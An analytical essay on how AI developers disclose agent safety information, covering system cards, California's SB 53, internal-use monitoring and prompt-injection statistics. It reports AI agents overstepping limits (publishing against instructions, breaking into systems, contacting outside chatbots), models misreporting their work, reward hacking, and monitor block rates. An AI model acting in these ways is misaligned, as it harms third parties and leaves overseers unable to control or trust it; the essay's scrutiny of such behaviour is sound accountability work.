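Apollo Research, another outside tester, declined to give a formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 because it expected that developing the necessary experiments would take significant time. Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, at least 20 business days is appropriate for evaluating most serious risks. Those four weeks are more than half the time that a typical leader spends at the top of Epoch's index, so a company that waits gives up a real competitive advantage.

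Still, rushed testing would more likely lead to a thin report than a late one. Google said that it had finished testing Gemini 2.5 Pro before the release, so only the writing and internal approval could account for the delay. And when OpenAI released GPT-5.4 Pro, it had time to run a set of capability benchmarks and publish the scores the same day. Mahajan and the co-author couldn't find any sign that it had also run safety tests on the Pro version.

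Some tests continue after launch. Outside testers worked on GPT-4o from early March to late June 2024, and OpenAI launched it on 13 May. A system card written for launch day couldn't have included the last six weeks of findings. OpenAI could have published what it had and added the rest later, so continued testing explains an incomplete card better than a missing one.

Companies may also finish a long review and publish nothing. Under an order that President Trump signed in June 2026, the US government asks developers for access to their most advanced models up to 30 days before release. The scheme is voluntary, and CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that neither side has to release the results or even say that a review took place. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said his company had submitted its Astra model. If a review lasts a month, lack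 of time can't be the reason the public learns nothing from it.

Money probably matters more for small developers. The accidental $6,000 bill was for one benchmark on one expensive system, and a company selling a specialised agent might find a full set of tests hard to afford. Mahajan and the co-author think that one to three people, a small team next to the staff of a leading developer, could run existing tests on every major release, and that the main obstacle is the price of computing. Cost is also no reason to withhold a test that someone has already paid for, as HubSpot did with its security test.

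### Products that change and tests that don't match

A developer can swap an agent's model, rewrite its instructions or add a tool without changing the agent's name or version number, and each change makes earlier test results a little less reliable. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) notes that major capability updates, training adjustments and safety measures rarely lead to matching updates in a model's documentation. Of the 30 agents that Staufer and colleagues indexed, 24 first appeared or received major new agent features in 2024 or 2025. Nine enterprise agents let the customer choose between models from different suppliers, so their developers can't describe a single standard version.

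This explains why documents are out of date much better than it explains why they are missing. A report that gives a date and an exact version stays useful after the product changes, because readers can tell what it no longer covers. Outside researchers often leave out this detail too. Only 7 of the 40 research records in *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* identified the model as precisely as a dated version would.

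A more serious obstacle is that there is no agreed way to measure an agent's safety. A developer that wants to report on it has to choose the tests, the harness and the passing mark, and critics can object to all of them. xAI's framework made release conditional on its model being dishonest less than half the time on MASK, a benchmark for lying. ailabwatch responded that MASK has almost nothing to do with the catastrophic behaviour the framework was meant to prevent. A company that expects this reaction may prefer to publish a general statement. Model cards for open-weight models often contain one, such as a warning that the model may generate harmful content, without explaining how the model was tested or when its safeguards failed.

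But capability tests have similar problems, and companies publish the results anyway. Mahajan and the co-author compiled scores for the leading models of early 2026. On a difficult exam taken with tools, GPT-5.4 Pro scored 58.7%, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 53.1% and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 51.4%. According to a footnote, the scores aren't strictly comparable because the companies gave their models different tools. All three companies still published numbers that made their products look good. The agents in the Index also have more published capability benchmarks than safety results.

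### No company sees the whole agent

A business might use HubSpot's templates to build an agent that answers customers' emails. OpenAI, which supplies the model, doesn't know what this agent is for. HubSpot can't predict every use its customers will invent, and the business can't inspect the model. If the agent promises a refund that the business doesn't offer, each of the three could reasonably think that another should have tested for it.

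Outside tools add another party, and twenty of the indexed agents support the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting an agent to other software. An agent that reads a shipping company's records through such a connection might behave differently after the company changes its system, even if nobody has changed the agent. Staufer and colleagues argue that this chain means tests of the model alone may give buyers and regulators false assurance, and that no single organisation is clearly responsible for the result.

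The chain can also start before the model is finished, because developers sometimes train a model on text or feedback from another company's model. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* calls the result a hidden heritage problem, in which a business using the new model can't tell whether the model's tendency to refuse certain requests came from its developer or from the older model.

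This fragmentation does not seem to be the main cause of the lack of disclosure, because companies that control most of the layers do not consistently publish more. OpenAI makes the model and the harness for ChatGPT Agent and can see how people use it, and the product has one of the few agent-specific system cards. But Moonshot AI also develops its own models, and it tied with Manus for the least safety information in the Index, with one of eight fields filled. Although Perplexity relies on other companies' models for its Comet browser, it builds the browser and has direct access to the environment where the agent works. It could therefore test the finished product against prompt injection and publish the results, which are missing from Comet's entry in the Index.

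A divided supply chain is therefore a good explanation for the lack of tests on a customer's finished agent, but it doesn't explain why a platform provider discloses so little about the parts it controls.

### Why buyers don't force companies to speak

According to a well-known argument in economics, none of this should last. In separate 1981 papers, Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed that sellers may reveal the quality of their products without any law requiring it. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Silence is Safest* (2018) summarizes the process, which economists call unravelling. The seller with the best product discloses, so buyers conclude that a silent seller doesn't have the best. That gives the next-best seller a reason to disclose, and so on down the line.

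Suppose five agents would be worth 100, 80, 60, 40 and 20 to a fully informed buyer. Disclosure is free and always truthful. The buyer can't tell apart the agents whose sellers disclose nothing, so she values each of them at the group's average.

| Agents still silent | Value of a silent agent to the buyer | What the best of them does |
|---|---|---|
| 100, 80, 60, 40, 20 | 60 | Discloses and gets 100 |
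| 80, 60, 40, 20 | 50 | Discloses and gets 80 |
| 60, 40, 20 | 40 | Discloses and gets 60 |
| 40, 20 | 30 | Discloses and gets 40 |
| 20 | 20 | Gains nothing by disclosing |

Only the worst seller stays silent, and the buyer knows exactly what its silence means.

If disclosure costs 55, the best seller would keep only 45 of its 100 by disclosing, which is less than the 60 it gets by staying silent. Every other seller would end up with even less by disclosing, so no seller discloses. The buyer then values all five agents, including the worst, at the average of 60.

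If disclosure costs 25, the process stops partway. When all the sellers start out silent, the seller of the 100 agent discloses because it keeps 75 instead of 60. The seller of the 80 agent then discloses because it keeps 55 instead of 50. But the seller of the 60 agent stays silent, because it would keep only 35 by disclosing and gets 40 by staying silent with the two below it. The buyer sees two reports and three silent sellers, and can't tell a decent agent from the worst. The actual market looks rather similar, with a few detailed system cards and a large silent group, but the resemblance doesn't prove that cost is the reason.

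Disclosure has drawbacks for developers besides the cost of testing. A detailed report can help rivals and attackers, and it gives journalists a list of faults. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 describes the model claiming work it hadn't done, taking destructive actions and going beyond what the user wanted. SpaceXAI published nothing comparable for Grok 4.5. A buyer who reasons as Grossman and Milgrom assumed would treat the missing report as a bad sign, but one who only searches for known problems might conclude that Grok is safer, and OpenAI would lose a sale because it disclosed its model's faults.

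American law adds to the imbalance. CNA's *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* explains that there is no broad duty to disclose dangerous model behaviour, while the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, can pursue a company whose claims about its safeguards prove inaccurate. It can also act when a company misleads people by concealing known weaknesses. A company that never looked for weaknesses has fewer to conceal, which is an unfortunate reason not to test. (Companies have similar worries about liability when they decide whether to report incidents.)

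Buyers must also notice that safety documentation is missing. Mahajan and the co-author care about AI safety enough to run their own tests, yet they realised that GPT-5.2 Pro had no system card only after using it by mistake. An office manager comparing invoicing tools is unlikely to check. The gap is even harder to notice when a company has published a safety framework and a system card for the underlying model, because a buyer who looks will find something with "safety" in the title.

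The argument also depends on truthful disclosure. *Optimal disclosure decisions when there are penalties for nondisclosure* ties the result to a setting where antifraud laws are strong enough to keep sellers honest. For agents, lies may be less of a problem than claims nobody can check. When a test is private, like the one OpenAI used for prompt injection in ChatGPT Agent, a buyer can't easily tell whether a good score reflects a safe agent or an easy test. If buyers discount every such score, a company with a very safe agent gains little by publishing one.

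Grossman and Milgrom also assumed that sellers know how good their products are. But some companies that have published no safety results may never have tested their agents. A buyer can then infer little from their silence, because an untested agent could be excellent or terrible.

Buyers also disagree about what makes an agent better. *Silence is Safest* is about non-disclosure when the audience's preferences are uncertain, as they are here. A bank might pay more for an agent that asks for approval at every step, while a small business might not tolerate the same agent. A company that publishes how often its agent stops to ask will please some customers and lose others, and may not know in advance which group is larger.

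Even perfect unravelling would reveal only what buyers care about, because the values of 100 and 20 in the example are values to the buyer. Someone buying a booking agent has good reason to ask whether it might waste her money, but much less reason to ask whether it overloads an airline's website or ignores the site's rules. Those problems harm the airline, which isn't a party to the sale.

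## What can outsiders know about agents that companies run before release?

When a company sells an agent, customers can at least ask for test results, but an agent that a developer runs only for itself has no customers to ask for them. Staufer and colleagues included only publicly available agents, so their count leaves out internal use, meaning that a developer trains, tests and runs models and agents inside the company.

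That is a large omission, because many of the agent incidents companies disclosed in 2026 happened during internal use. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face were taking an internal test, and Anthropic's Claude models hacked three companies during testing, as Gioino (2026) recounts in *We can't trust them completely*. On 20 September an OpenAI agent in training contacted a public chatbot, although OpenAI meant it to work offline, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. The system card can't help a company that an agent attacks during a test, because developers normally publish one at release or later. Until then, outsiders depend mostly on what developers volunteer.

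### OpenAI's undated pause

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes a model built to work alone for very long periods. About two months earlier, OpenAI had announced that this model had disproved a conjecture in geometry. During limited internal use, the model did things that OpenAI's pre-release tests hadn't caught. OpenAI told it to report some results only on Slack, but it published them on GitHub. On another task, it tried to get other systems' private solutions to the problem it was working on.

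OpenAI paused access to the model. Before restoring limited access, the company built new tests from the failures, trained the model to remember its instructions for longer, and added a monitor that reviews a whole session instead of one action at a time. OpenAI also described some of what the new safeguards missed, including the model's failed attempt to get into other employees' computing environments.

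The post doesn't give a date for the pause. Access had resumed "several weeks" before 20 July, so the public learned of the pause at least that long after it began, and perhaps months after. OpenAI didn't disclose how many employees had used the model or how many incidents there had been. To check the new safeguards, it replayed "a small set" of earlier sessions and found that they caught "considerably more" of the unwanted actions, but it didn't give a number. It rated everything the safeguards missed as low in severity, and outsiders can't check that rating.

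Outsiders saw one of these incidents at the time. The results on GitHub concerned a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. Other contestants noticed the method and cited it in several record-setting entries, but they couldn't have known that the model had gone against its instructions by posting it.

OpenAI was faster and more precise about the training incident of 20 September. Five days later, it reported that its monitoring had raised an alert after 15 minutes and that the training run had stopped about two and a half hours after that. So a company can publish a short, dated account within a week when it chooses to.

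### Thirty thousand agents at Anthropic

On 17 September 2026, Anthropic published figures on the agents that help build its models, which Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes in detail. In August, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. A monitor screened every action before the agent carried it out, and blocked about one in 47,000. Since the agents made more than a billion decisions that month, the monitor must have blocked at least 21,000 of them.

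A second system reviews what agents have already done. It flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated checks and passes about 50 of the most serious cases, or roughly one in 2,000 of those flagged, to people.

These numbers give outsiders a sense of scale they didn't have before, but the numbers are hard to interpret. A low rate of blocking could mean that the agents behave well or that the monitor misses a lot. To tell which, an outsider would need to know how often the monitor lets harmful actions through and how often it stops harmless ones. The figures also cover only one platform. The Claude models that hacked three companies were running without the safety monitoring that Anthropic uses on its public versions, so "every action" doesn't mean every action by every agent at Anthropic.

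Anthropic also estimated that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. "Leads" is the second-highest level on a scale from Epoch AI and means the AI does most of a task from a brief request while a person supervises. Anthropic based the estimate on Slack messages and other internal records. Another company could use the same scale, but nobody outside Anthropic can check the 26% figure against those records.

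Anthropic also disclosed how it divides its computing power. In a sample week in July, about 6% of the computing used for AI research went to safety work. For research that AI carried out itself, the share was 12%. CNA's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* reports that Anthropic considers these figures conservative, because it counted work as capability work if it helped safety and capability equally. That seems a reasonable way to count, but outsiders can't tell whether that one week was typical.

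The figures were between a few weeks and two months old when Anthropic published them. It plans to publish them regularly, which would let readers follow the trend even if they doubt the absolute numbers. The day before Anthropic's publication, OpenAI had promised regular reports on unexpected behaviour by its models and released the first six. The two kinds of disclosure complement each other, because Anthropic's rates don't describe what a blocked agent was trying to do, and a few case reports can't establish how common such behaviour is.

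### Anthropic's Risk Reports

Anthropic makes a fuller argument about danger in its periodic Risk Reports. The February 2026 report covered Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models. In one section, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of these models causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR (2026), an outside testing organisation, reviewed that section using unpublished material from Anthropic and released its findings on 8 May, three months after Opus 4.6 came out.

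METR agreed with the conclusion but not with the argument for it. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the model, which METR thought provided little evidence about the overall risk because of its small sample, framing and coarse answer options. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR wrote that it would likely have rejected the conclusion if it had seen only the evidence in the report. It accepted the conclusion because of later evidence, such as its own tests and the absence of any public report of Opus 4.6 automating a key field.

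By then Anthropic had a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, which it had announced on 7 April. According to a footnote in METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, neither the Risk Report nor the review applies to it, so this careful outside check did not cover the company's most capable model.

Anthropic published another Risk Report in August. METR read both the public version and a private one, and from mid-August to late October it also examined internal data and interviewed employees. Its findings came out on 5 November. METR concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to Boston 25 News' *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and attributed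 much of the increase to help from AI.

Anthropic's redactions kept METR from publishing more detailed estimates. Readers therefore know that the August report understated the acceleration, but not by how much. METR doesn't accept payment for this work, although AI companies give it free use of their models.

### Mythos Preview and GPT-6.1 Astra

Anthropic published documentation for Claude Mythos Preview without making the model generally available. Outsiders who couldn't use the model could at least debate the numbers in the documentation.

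*Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* examines Anthropic's estimates of how quickly its models were improving on a version of Epoch's capability index. If the faster trend starts at Opus 4.5, the rate nearly doubles, from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year. If it starts at Opus 4.6, the rate more than quadruples, from 15.7 to 67.4. The author then read the two models' scores off Anthropic's graph and found a jump of about eight points in two months, which used to take about six. But a quadrupled rate implies more than eight months' progress in that time, and the author suspected that the graph reading might be off. The model's exact score would have settled this.

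Anthropic had also estimated that the model made its staff four times as productive, and argued that this effect would have to be about ten times larger to double the pace of AI progress. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* disputes this. A gain ten times larger would be fortyfold, and the author guesses that progress would already double if people worked about five times as fast. That guess relies on a model of how research works and may be wrong, but Anthropic's readers could see the company's assumption and challenge it.

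The public learned about GPT-6.1 Astra when the Wall Street Journal reported on 28 September 2026 that OpenAI had shelved the model, which it had planned to release in October. The Free Press Journal's *More Deceptive Than Predecessor* credits the Wall Street Journal with breaking the story. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, explained the decision to the Wall Street Journal, so the story wasn't a leak in the usual sense. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports Jain saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within what users had authorised and on telling them what it had done. The model had got better at finishing difficult tasks, and Jain described a trade-off between persistence and restraint.

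The model did worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations, which the Journal's report didn't name. Without scores, outsiders couldn't judge whether the decline was slight or alarming. OpenAI planned to keep refining the underlying model, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*. By mid-November, Epoch AI's *Our latest work* listed tests of a GPT-6.2 Astra. Without the names of the two evaluations, a customer can't check whether the newer model does better on them.

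OpenAI deserves some credit for giving up a release and letting a senior employee explain why. But the public got only a few quotations about the model, which had a known problem, and much more information about Mythos Preview.

A company that shelves a release may still use the model internally. Jain said that OpenAI sets a particularly high bar for models it releases to users. Outsiders can't tell from this what bar it sets for models that only its staff use.

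### Safeguards that are switched off

Alan Chan and Sam Manning, researchers at the think tank GovAI, raised this problem at a briefing in Washington on 29 September. Chan said that models inside AI companies "haven't necessarily gone through a bunch of safety testing" and that "internal safeguards have not been deployed". He thought this was potentially a factor in some recent incidents, though he didn't name any. He also suspected that the evaluations companies publish before a release don't represent how they have used the model. Chan and Manning have ties to AI companies, as they had just published a paper with OpenAI's chief scientist and one of Anthropic's founders.

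Gioino notes that both companies had already conceded part of the point. OpenAI said its safeguards were "intentionally not enabled" during the test that led to the Hugging Face break-in. Anthropic said in July that its models lacked the public versions' monitoring and filters when they hacked the three companies.

To measure how well a model can hack, a developer has to switch off some of the safeguards that make it refuse. The safety of the test then depends much more on the barriers around the model, which outsiders usually can't inspect.

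Chan's warning is best supported for tests of this kind. It applies less well to Anthropic's everyday research agents if a monitor screens every action on the company's main platform, as its September figures indicate. OpenAI acknowledged in a July post that its tests had missed the long-running model's failures, which supports Chan's complaint about published evaluations.

### What California receives

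The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), a law on the most powerful AI models, requires a large developer to publish a framework that describes how it assesses and manages catastrophic risk from using its own models internally. The developer must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any such assessment every three months, unless it notifies the Office in writing of another reasonable schedule.

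The public can read the framework but not the internal-use summaries. Developers submit the summaries confidentially, only staff who need the information may see them, and they are exempt from California's public records law. From 2027 the Office will publish an annual report with anonymised totals, but the law only requires it to cover critical safety incidents. Officials may pass incident and whistleblower reports to the Legislature, the governor or the federal government, but the clause that allows this does not mention the summaries.

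An earlier version of the bill would have required companies to publish their internal-use risk assessments. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) lists the removal of this requirement among the changes lawmakers made to address opponents' concerns. Another reason, stated in the law itself, is that the assessments may contain information that could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident.

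Even the Office may not learn much. The summary it receives need not include the evidence behind the assessment. A "catastrophic" risk is one of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, and an agent that breaks into one company's servers could do far less harm than that.

SB 53 requires a developer to publish a report on an individual model only when it makes the model available to others for use, and giving it to outsiders mainly for evaluation doesn't count. If a company shelves a model before any customer uses it, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra, it doesn't have to publish this report. In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing SB 53, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) describe the law as trusting companies to disclose evidence while empowering government bodies to verify it. They add that California still has to strengthen its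 capacity to evaluate AI systems and prepare for AI that automates its own development.

### Should companies publish more about unreleased systems?

Companies and their critics agree on quite a lot about agents run before release. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* accepts that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow as the models become more capable. Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* quotes Anthropic as writing in September that "the public needs more information". Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* argues that public benchmarks can't show how much AI is speeding up its own development, and that showing this takes evidence from inside the companies.

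Publication also lets other people find mistakes. METR caught the miscounted survey answer, and Redwood's author challenged an estimate that Anthropic's staff had presumably reviewed. By contrast, OpenAI relied on its own measurements when it announced in September that it had built an automated "research intern".

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, defended the redactions in METR's November report. In a statement that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. But he argued that explaining exactly what drives the speedup would expose commercially sensitive information and give others "a roadmap" for going faster, which would worsen the risks that METR is worried about.

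This is a serious argument that a safety-minded critic could share. It is also convenient for Anthropic, which was preparing to sell shares to the public that month. Outsiders can't tell how much each motive mattered without seeing what the company removed.

McCandlish's argument also covers only some of what companies currently withhold. A research method might help a rival, but it is hard to see how a rival would benefit from knowing the date of OpenAI's pause or the number of incidents that led to it. Naming the two evaluations on which GPT-6.1 Astra did worse also seems fairly harmless, unless it would help someone train a model to pass them. But a company has good reason to keep the details of a weakness private until it has fixed it.

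SB 53 already has a procedure for documents that contain both publishable and sensitive information. When a developer redacts a document it has to publish, it must describe what it removed and why, as far as it safely can, and keep the full version for five years. Lawmakers could have applied the same procedure to the summaries of internal use. These summaries have no public version, so the public can't even tell how much is being withheld.

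## What should the documentation of an agent contain?

A company that wanted to publish everything about its agent would still have to decide what to include, and most existing formats describe only parts of an agent. Datasheets describe the data a model learnt from. Model cards describe what a model is for and how it fails, according to Mozilla's *Building a Model Card for Sovereign, Measurable AI Memory*. System cards can describe a whole product, though developers usually write them about a model. Staufer and colleagues list a dozen documentation formats, including "AI nutrition facts", but consider none comparable to the agent cards in their own Index and its 2024 predecessor.

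Each agent card in the Index has six groups of fields: the product, the company behind it, its technical capabilities, its autonomy and controls, its interactions with other systems, and its safety. The researchers recorded the agent's features rather than those of the underlying model. This format suits agents well, and developers could use a similar one to publish information that only they have.

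### What a model card can't tell a buyer

A model can behave very differently depending on one setting. Researchers at Cisco, a networking and security company, measured how often an attacker could get a model to break its rules over several turns of conversation. Attacks on xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast succeeded 88.3% of the time with reasoning mode off, which is the default, and 43.5% with it on, according to SC Media's *Cisco study finds major frontier models susceptible to multi-turn prompt injection attacks*. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (2026) adds that the researchers saw no public benchmark or model card that showed this kind of variation. Someone buying an agent built on Grok would need to know which setting it uses, and only the agent developer can tell them.

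Safeguards outside the model also matter. When Anthropic tested Claude Opus 5 in a browser without extra protection, 3.70% of prompt-injection attacks succeeded. The Space Lab's *Claude Opus 5 Just Crushed AI Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026) reports that none succeeded across 129 scenarios with a set of safeguards called "auto mode". Auto mode scans what the model reads for planted instructions and has a separate classifier review risky actions before they happen. Publishing both figures is good practice. But a travel company could build its own browser agent on Opus 5 without those safeguards, and its customers might wrongly assume that the 0% figure applies to that agent.

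### Ten fields for an agent's card

A card for the booking agent should begin with the model, its exact version, and settings such as reasoning mode. "Powered by Claude" or "powered by GPT" isn't enough to match the agent with a test result. If the agent sends easy requests to a cheaper model, the card should name that model too.

The card should also list the agent's tools and permissions. Singapore's draft framework for AI agents, published in January 2026, calls the set of tools and systems an agent may use its "action-space". It advises organisations to consider the scope of an agent's actions and whether they are reversible, according to Mondaq's *New Governance Frameworks Offer A Roadmap For Managing Risks*. So the card should mark irreversible actions, such as buying a non-refundable fare. It should also explain whether the agent follows a fixed workflow. Srikumar, Chmielinski and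 colleagues distinguish constrained agents, which use predefined tools and workflows, from unconstrained ones, which choose and chain tools as they go. For an unconstrained agent, a list of tools can understate the danger, because tools that seem harmless separately can be harmful together. For example, an agent that can read an employee's email and open web pages could copy the email into a form on a stranger's website.

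The documentation should have a separate field for default approval settings, because many customers will never change them. The field should list which actions require a person's approval, whether software enforces that requirement or the model is only instructed to ask, and who can turn it off.

Mozilla and Mila, a Canadian AI research institute, have designed a separate Agent Memory System Card for memory and data handling, because information about agents' memory is either missing or scattered across technical documents and marketing. The card opens with an overview of six topics: evidence that memory improves performance, evidence that information doesn't reach the wrong person or application, how users can edit and delete memories, what they can stop the system from remembering, how they can export all their memories, and where the data is stored. For the booking agent, the second topic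 would cover whether a colleague's request could reveal the traveller's passport number. Mozilla decided not to score systems because someone handling health records and someone running a research assistant will care about different parts of the card. An agent's card could link to a memory card like this instead of repeating its contents.

The sandbox field should describe what the agent's software can reach and whether anyone has tried to break out of the sandbox. In September 2026, an OpenAI agent that was meant to work offline contacted a public chatbot. An entry such as "runs in an isolated environment" records what the developer intended, so a buyer also needs the date and result of the last attempt to break the isolation.

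For monitoring, the card should list what the developer or deployer records, who reviews those records and how quickly they can act. It should also estimate what the monitoring misses. A deployer that knows the developer only reviews logs weekly might decide to monitor large payments itself.

A description of an agent's stop controls is much more useful if it includes the results of a short test. The developer can stop the agent at several points in a task, then report how long each stop took and which of the agent's actions remained in effect. For example, a traveller who stops a booking agent just after it sends a payment may still own a ticket. The documentation should also explain whether a customer can stop one agent without stopping all of them.

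The eighth field should report tests of the complete agent. These tests should use the harness, tools and default permissions that customers get, and the card should describe any differences. A developer that has run no such tests should say so, because a blank would be ambiguous. The ninth field should list known failures, including those found by outsiders. An entry of "none known" is also ambiguous unless the developer explains how and when it looked for failures.

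The last field is a dated log of changes. Each entry should record what changed (the model, the instructions, a tool, an approval rule) and which tests the developer reran afterwards. Without the log, a reader can't tell which of the other nine fields are still accurate.

OpenAI's system card for ChatGPT Agent does best on the eighth of these fields, because it reports a range of safety tests, and worst on the change log, because it kept its original date for more than a year. Adding a line for each change of model, with the tests that OpenAI repeated, would take little work and would let customers check whether the published results still described the product.

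### The Partnership on AI's recommendations

The Partnership on AI is a non-profit that brings together companies, researchers and civil society groups. Partnership on AI's *AI Disclosure Recommendations* (2026), a draft for testing, concerns reporting by a whole company. It has four parts:

- governance, such as what the board does about AI risk
- strategy, including how AI affects the company's finances and other people
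- the processes for finding and managing impacts, risks and opportunities
- metrics and targets.

The draft overlaps with the ten fields mainly in its last two parts, which suggest reporting on the safety of AI systems, incidents and audit results. But a company could follow the whole draft without describing any particular agent. If it sells a cautious scheduling assistant and a reckless purchasing agent, a company-wide incident count would combine incidents from both.

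A table at the end of the draft shows which readers use which documents. Partnership on AI rates model and system cards as "primary" reading for regulators, business customers, insurers and safety researchers. Investors and civil society groups use them often, but mainly rely on other reports. The table has no column for individual users, or for third parties such as the airline whose website the agent visits. They may be included under "stakeholders", but the traveller seems unlikely to read a sustainability report before sharing her card details.

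Unlike the ten fields, the draft covers how people who suffer harm can complain and get a remedy. The card for an agent that spends money should name the company that handles refunds.

It also raises a fair objection to a long card, which is that unnecessary detail can hide what matters. The reporting standards it draws on therefore say companies should leave out information that wouldn't affect a reader's decision. Partnership on AI's *Shaping AI Transparency Processes with NIST* similarly warns that documents which outsiders can't interpret make transparency "performative". Mozilla's format could address this by putting a short overview first and the evidence below. The traveller could read five lines on payment, approvals, data, stopping and refunds, while her employer's security team reads the rest.

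### Why a percentage needs its conditions

Numbers on a card are easy to misread. Suppose an attacker hides instructions in a web page and the agent follows them 2% of the time. If the attacker can make 15 independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.98¹⁵, or about 26%.

Now suppose another developer reports that attackers succeeded 2.3% of the time within 15 attempts. This agent is much safer, even though 2.3% is slightly higher than 2%. If the attempts are independent, its rate is about 0.16% per attempt, roughly a thirteenth of the first agent's. If a card gives only "prompt injection: 2%", readers can't tell which of these agents it describes.

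Readers can't reliably calculate the success rate over many attempts from the rate for one, because attempts aren't independent. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that a single strong attack on Claude Opus 4.5, an older model, worked 4.7% of the time. If attempts were independent, the success rate would be about 38% within ten attempts and over 99% within 100, but the measured rates were 33.6% and 63%. The pattern was similar for Claude Opus 5 on a later benchmark, where the rate was 0.2% for one attempt and 2.0% for 15, compared with about 3% for 15 independent attempts.

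A likely reason is that some tasks are much easier to attack than others. For example, an attacker might never hijack the booking agent in nine kinds of task but succeed 20% of the time in a tenth. The average is still 2% per attempt. Yet if we pick a task at random and allow 15 attempts, the attacker succeeds less than 10% of the time, because only the tenth kind of task is vulnerable. Developers should therefore publish the measured rates for one attempt and for several, and break them down by task so that the traveller can see whether the weak task is the one that involves her card.

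Scale also matters, because an attack success rate that seems negligible to one traveller may still be significant to the company that pays the refunds. If an agent meets 10,000 planted instructions across all its customers and follows 0.2% of them, attackers succeed about 20 times. This is only a rough guide, since real attacks may be weaker or cleverer than those in a benchmark.

The type of attack can change which model looks safer. In the Cisco study, single-message attacks succeeded against Amazon's Nova Micro 64.9% of the time and against Google's Gemini 3 Pro 18.1% of the time. Over several turns, the rate fell to 30.9% for Nova Micro and rose to 73.3% for Gemini. SC Media reports that Cisco wants companies to publish multi-turn results with every model release, broken down by the attacker's strategy. That seems right, since a buyer who saw only the single-message scores would choose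 the wrong model for a setting where attackers can send several messages.

A card that reports no successful attacks should still give the sample size. No attack succeeded in the 129 browser scenarios in Anthropic's test, but even if those scenarios were a random sample of the situations the agent will face, the true failure rate could be as high as about one scenario in 43 (the usual upper limit at 95% confidence). The true limit could be higher, because the scenarios weren't a random sample and attackers adapt once they know the defences. The card should therefore give the number of scenarios, the number of attempts in each, whether the attackers could adapt, and which safeguards were on.

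### Gray Swan's Frontier Hazard Tracker

Developers will still choose different test conditions, but a common test run by someone else avoids that problem. In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of how AI models behave on safety tests. Its researchers write the benchmarks, run new models on them and publish a report on each model. The site lists 17 benchmarks and 78 model reports, and draws on public competitions in which people try to break models for prize money.

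Gray Swan keeps the test items private so that they don't end up in training data. Outsiders therefore can't repeat the tests exactly, but they can at least compare companies' results.

Models differ widely on these tests. Besides prompt injection, the tracker measures reward hacking, in which an agent cheats to complete a task, for example by exploiting a loophole in the scoring.

| Test and unit | Lowest reported rate | Highest reported rate |
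|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection, success within 15 attempts | Gemini 4 Argon, 2.3% | Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, 94.3% |
| Reward hacking, share of runs with cheating (average of 25 scenarios) | GPT-6.2 Astra, 0.8% | Gemini 3.8 Flash, 62.8% |
| November 2026 attack competition, success per attempt | GPT-6.1 Terra, 0.3% | Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, 11.4% |

The first two rows come from an iAfrica article based on TechCrunch's reporting, and the third comes from the tracker itself. Google made both the model that best resisted prompt injection and the one with the highest rate of cheating, so a company's general reputation is a poor guide. Open-weight models tended to do worse on prompt injection. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* gives 64.7% for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. Nvidia's Nemotron appears in the table with both 11.4% and 94.3% because the tests use different attacks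 and count attempts differently.

The tracker's coverage is uneven. At launch, Gray Swan had chemical-misuse results for 54 models but reward-hacking results for only 20, and GPT-6.2 Astra had twice as many results as Gemini 4 Neon. More importantly for agents, the tracker ranks models, so even a test of how a model behaves as an agent doesn't cover the harness of a particular travel product. Zico Kolter, Gray Swan's co-founder, had a different reader in mind when he told TechCrunch that a company hosting an open-weight model itself wants to know it has "reasonable alignment built in". That company will write its own harness, so the model's default behaviour is a sensible starting point.

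iAfrica reports that Gray Swan says it pays for its public evaluations itself and controls the findings. It also does business with companies whose models it ranks. When it announced a $40 million funding round, Gray Swan advertised that 11 recent system cards cited its work, including cards from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. Gray Swan's *The Evaluation Frontier Labs Trust Before They Ship* offers developers private attack testing and safety training for open-weight models. This doesn't make the scores wrong. The same access and expertise probably make the tests better, and NIST has published research with the company. But Gray Swan has a commercial reason not to upset its customers, and private test items make favouritism harder to detect.

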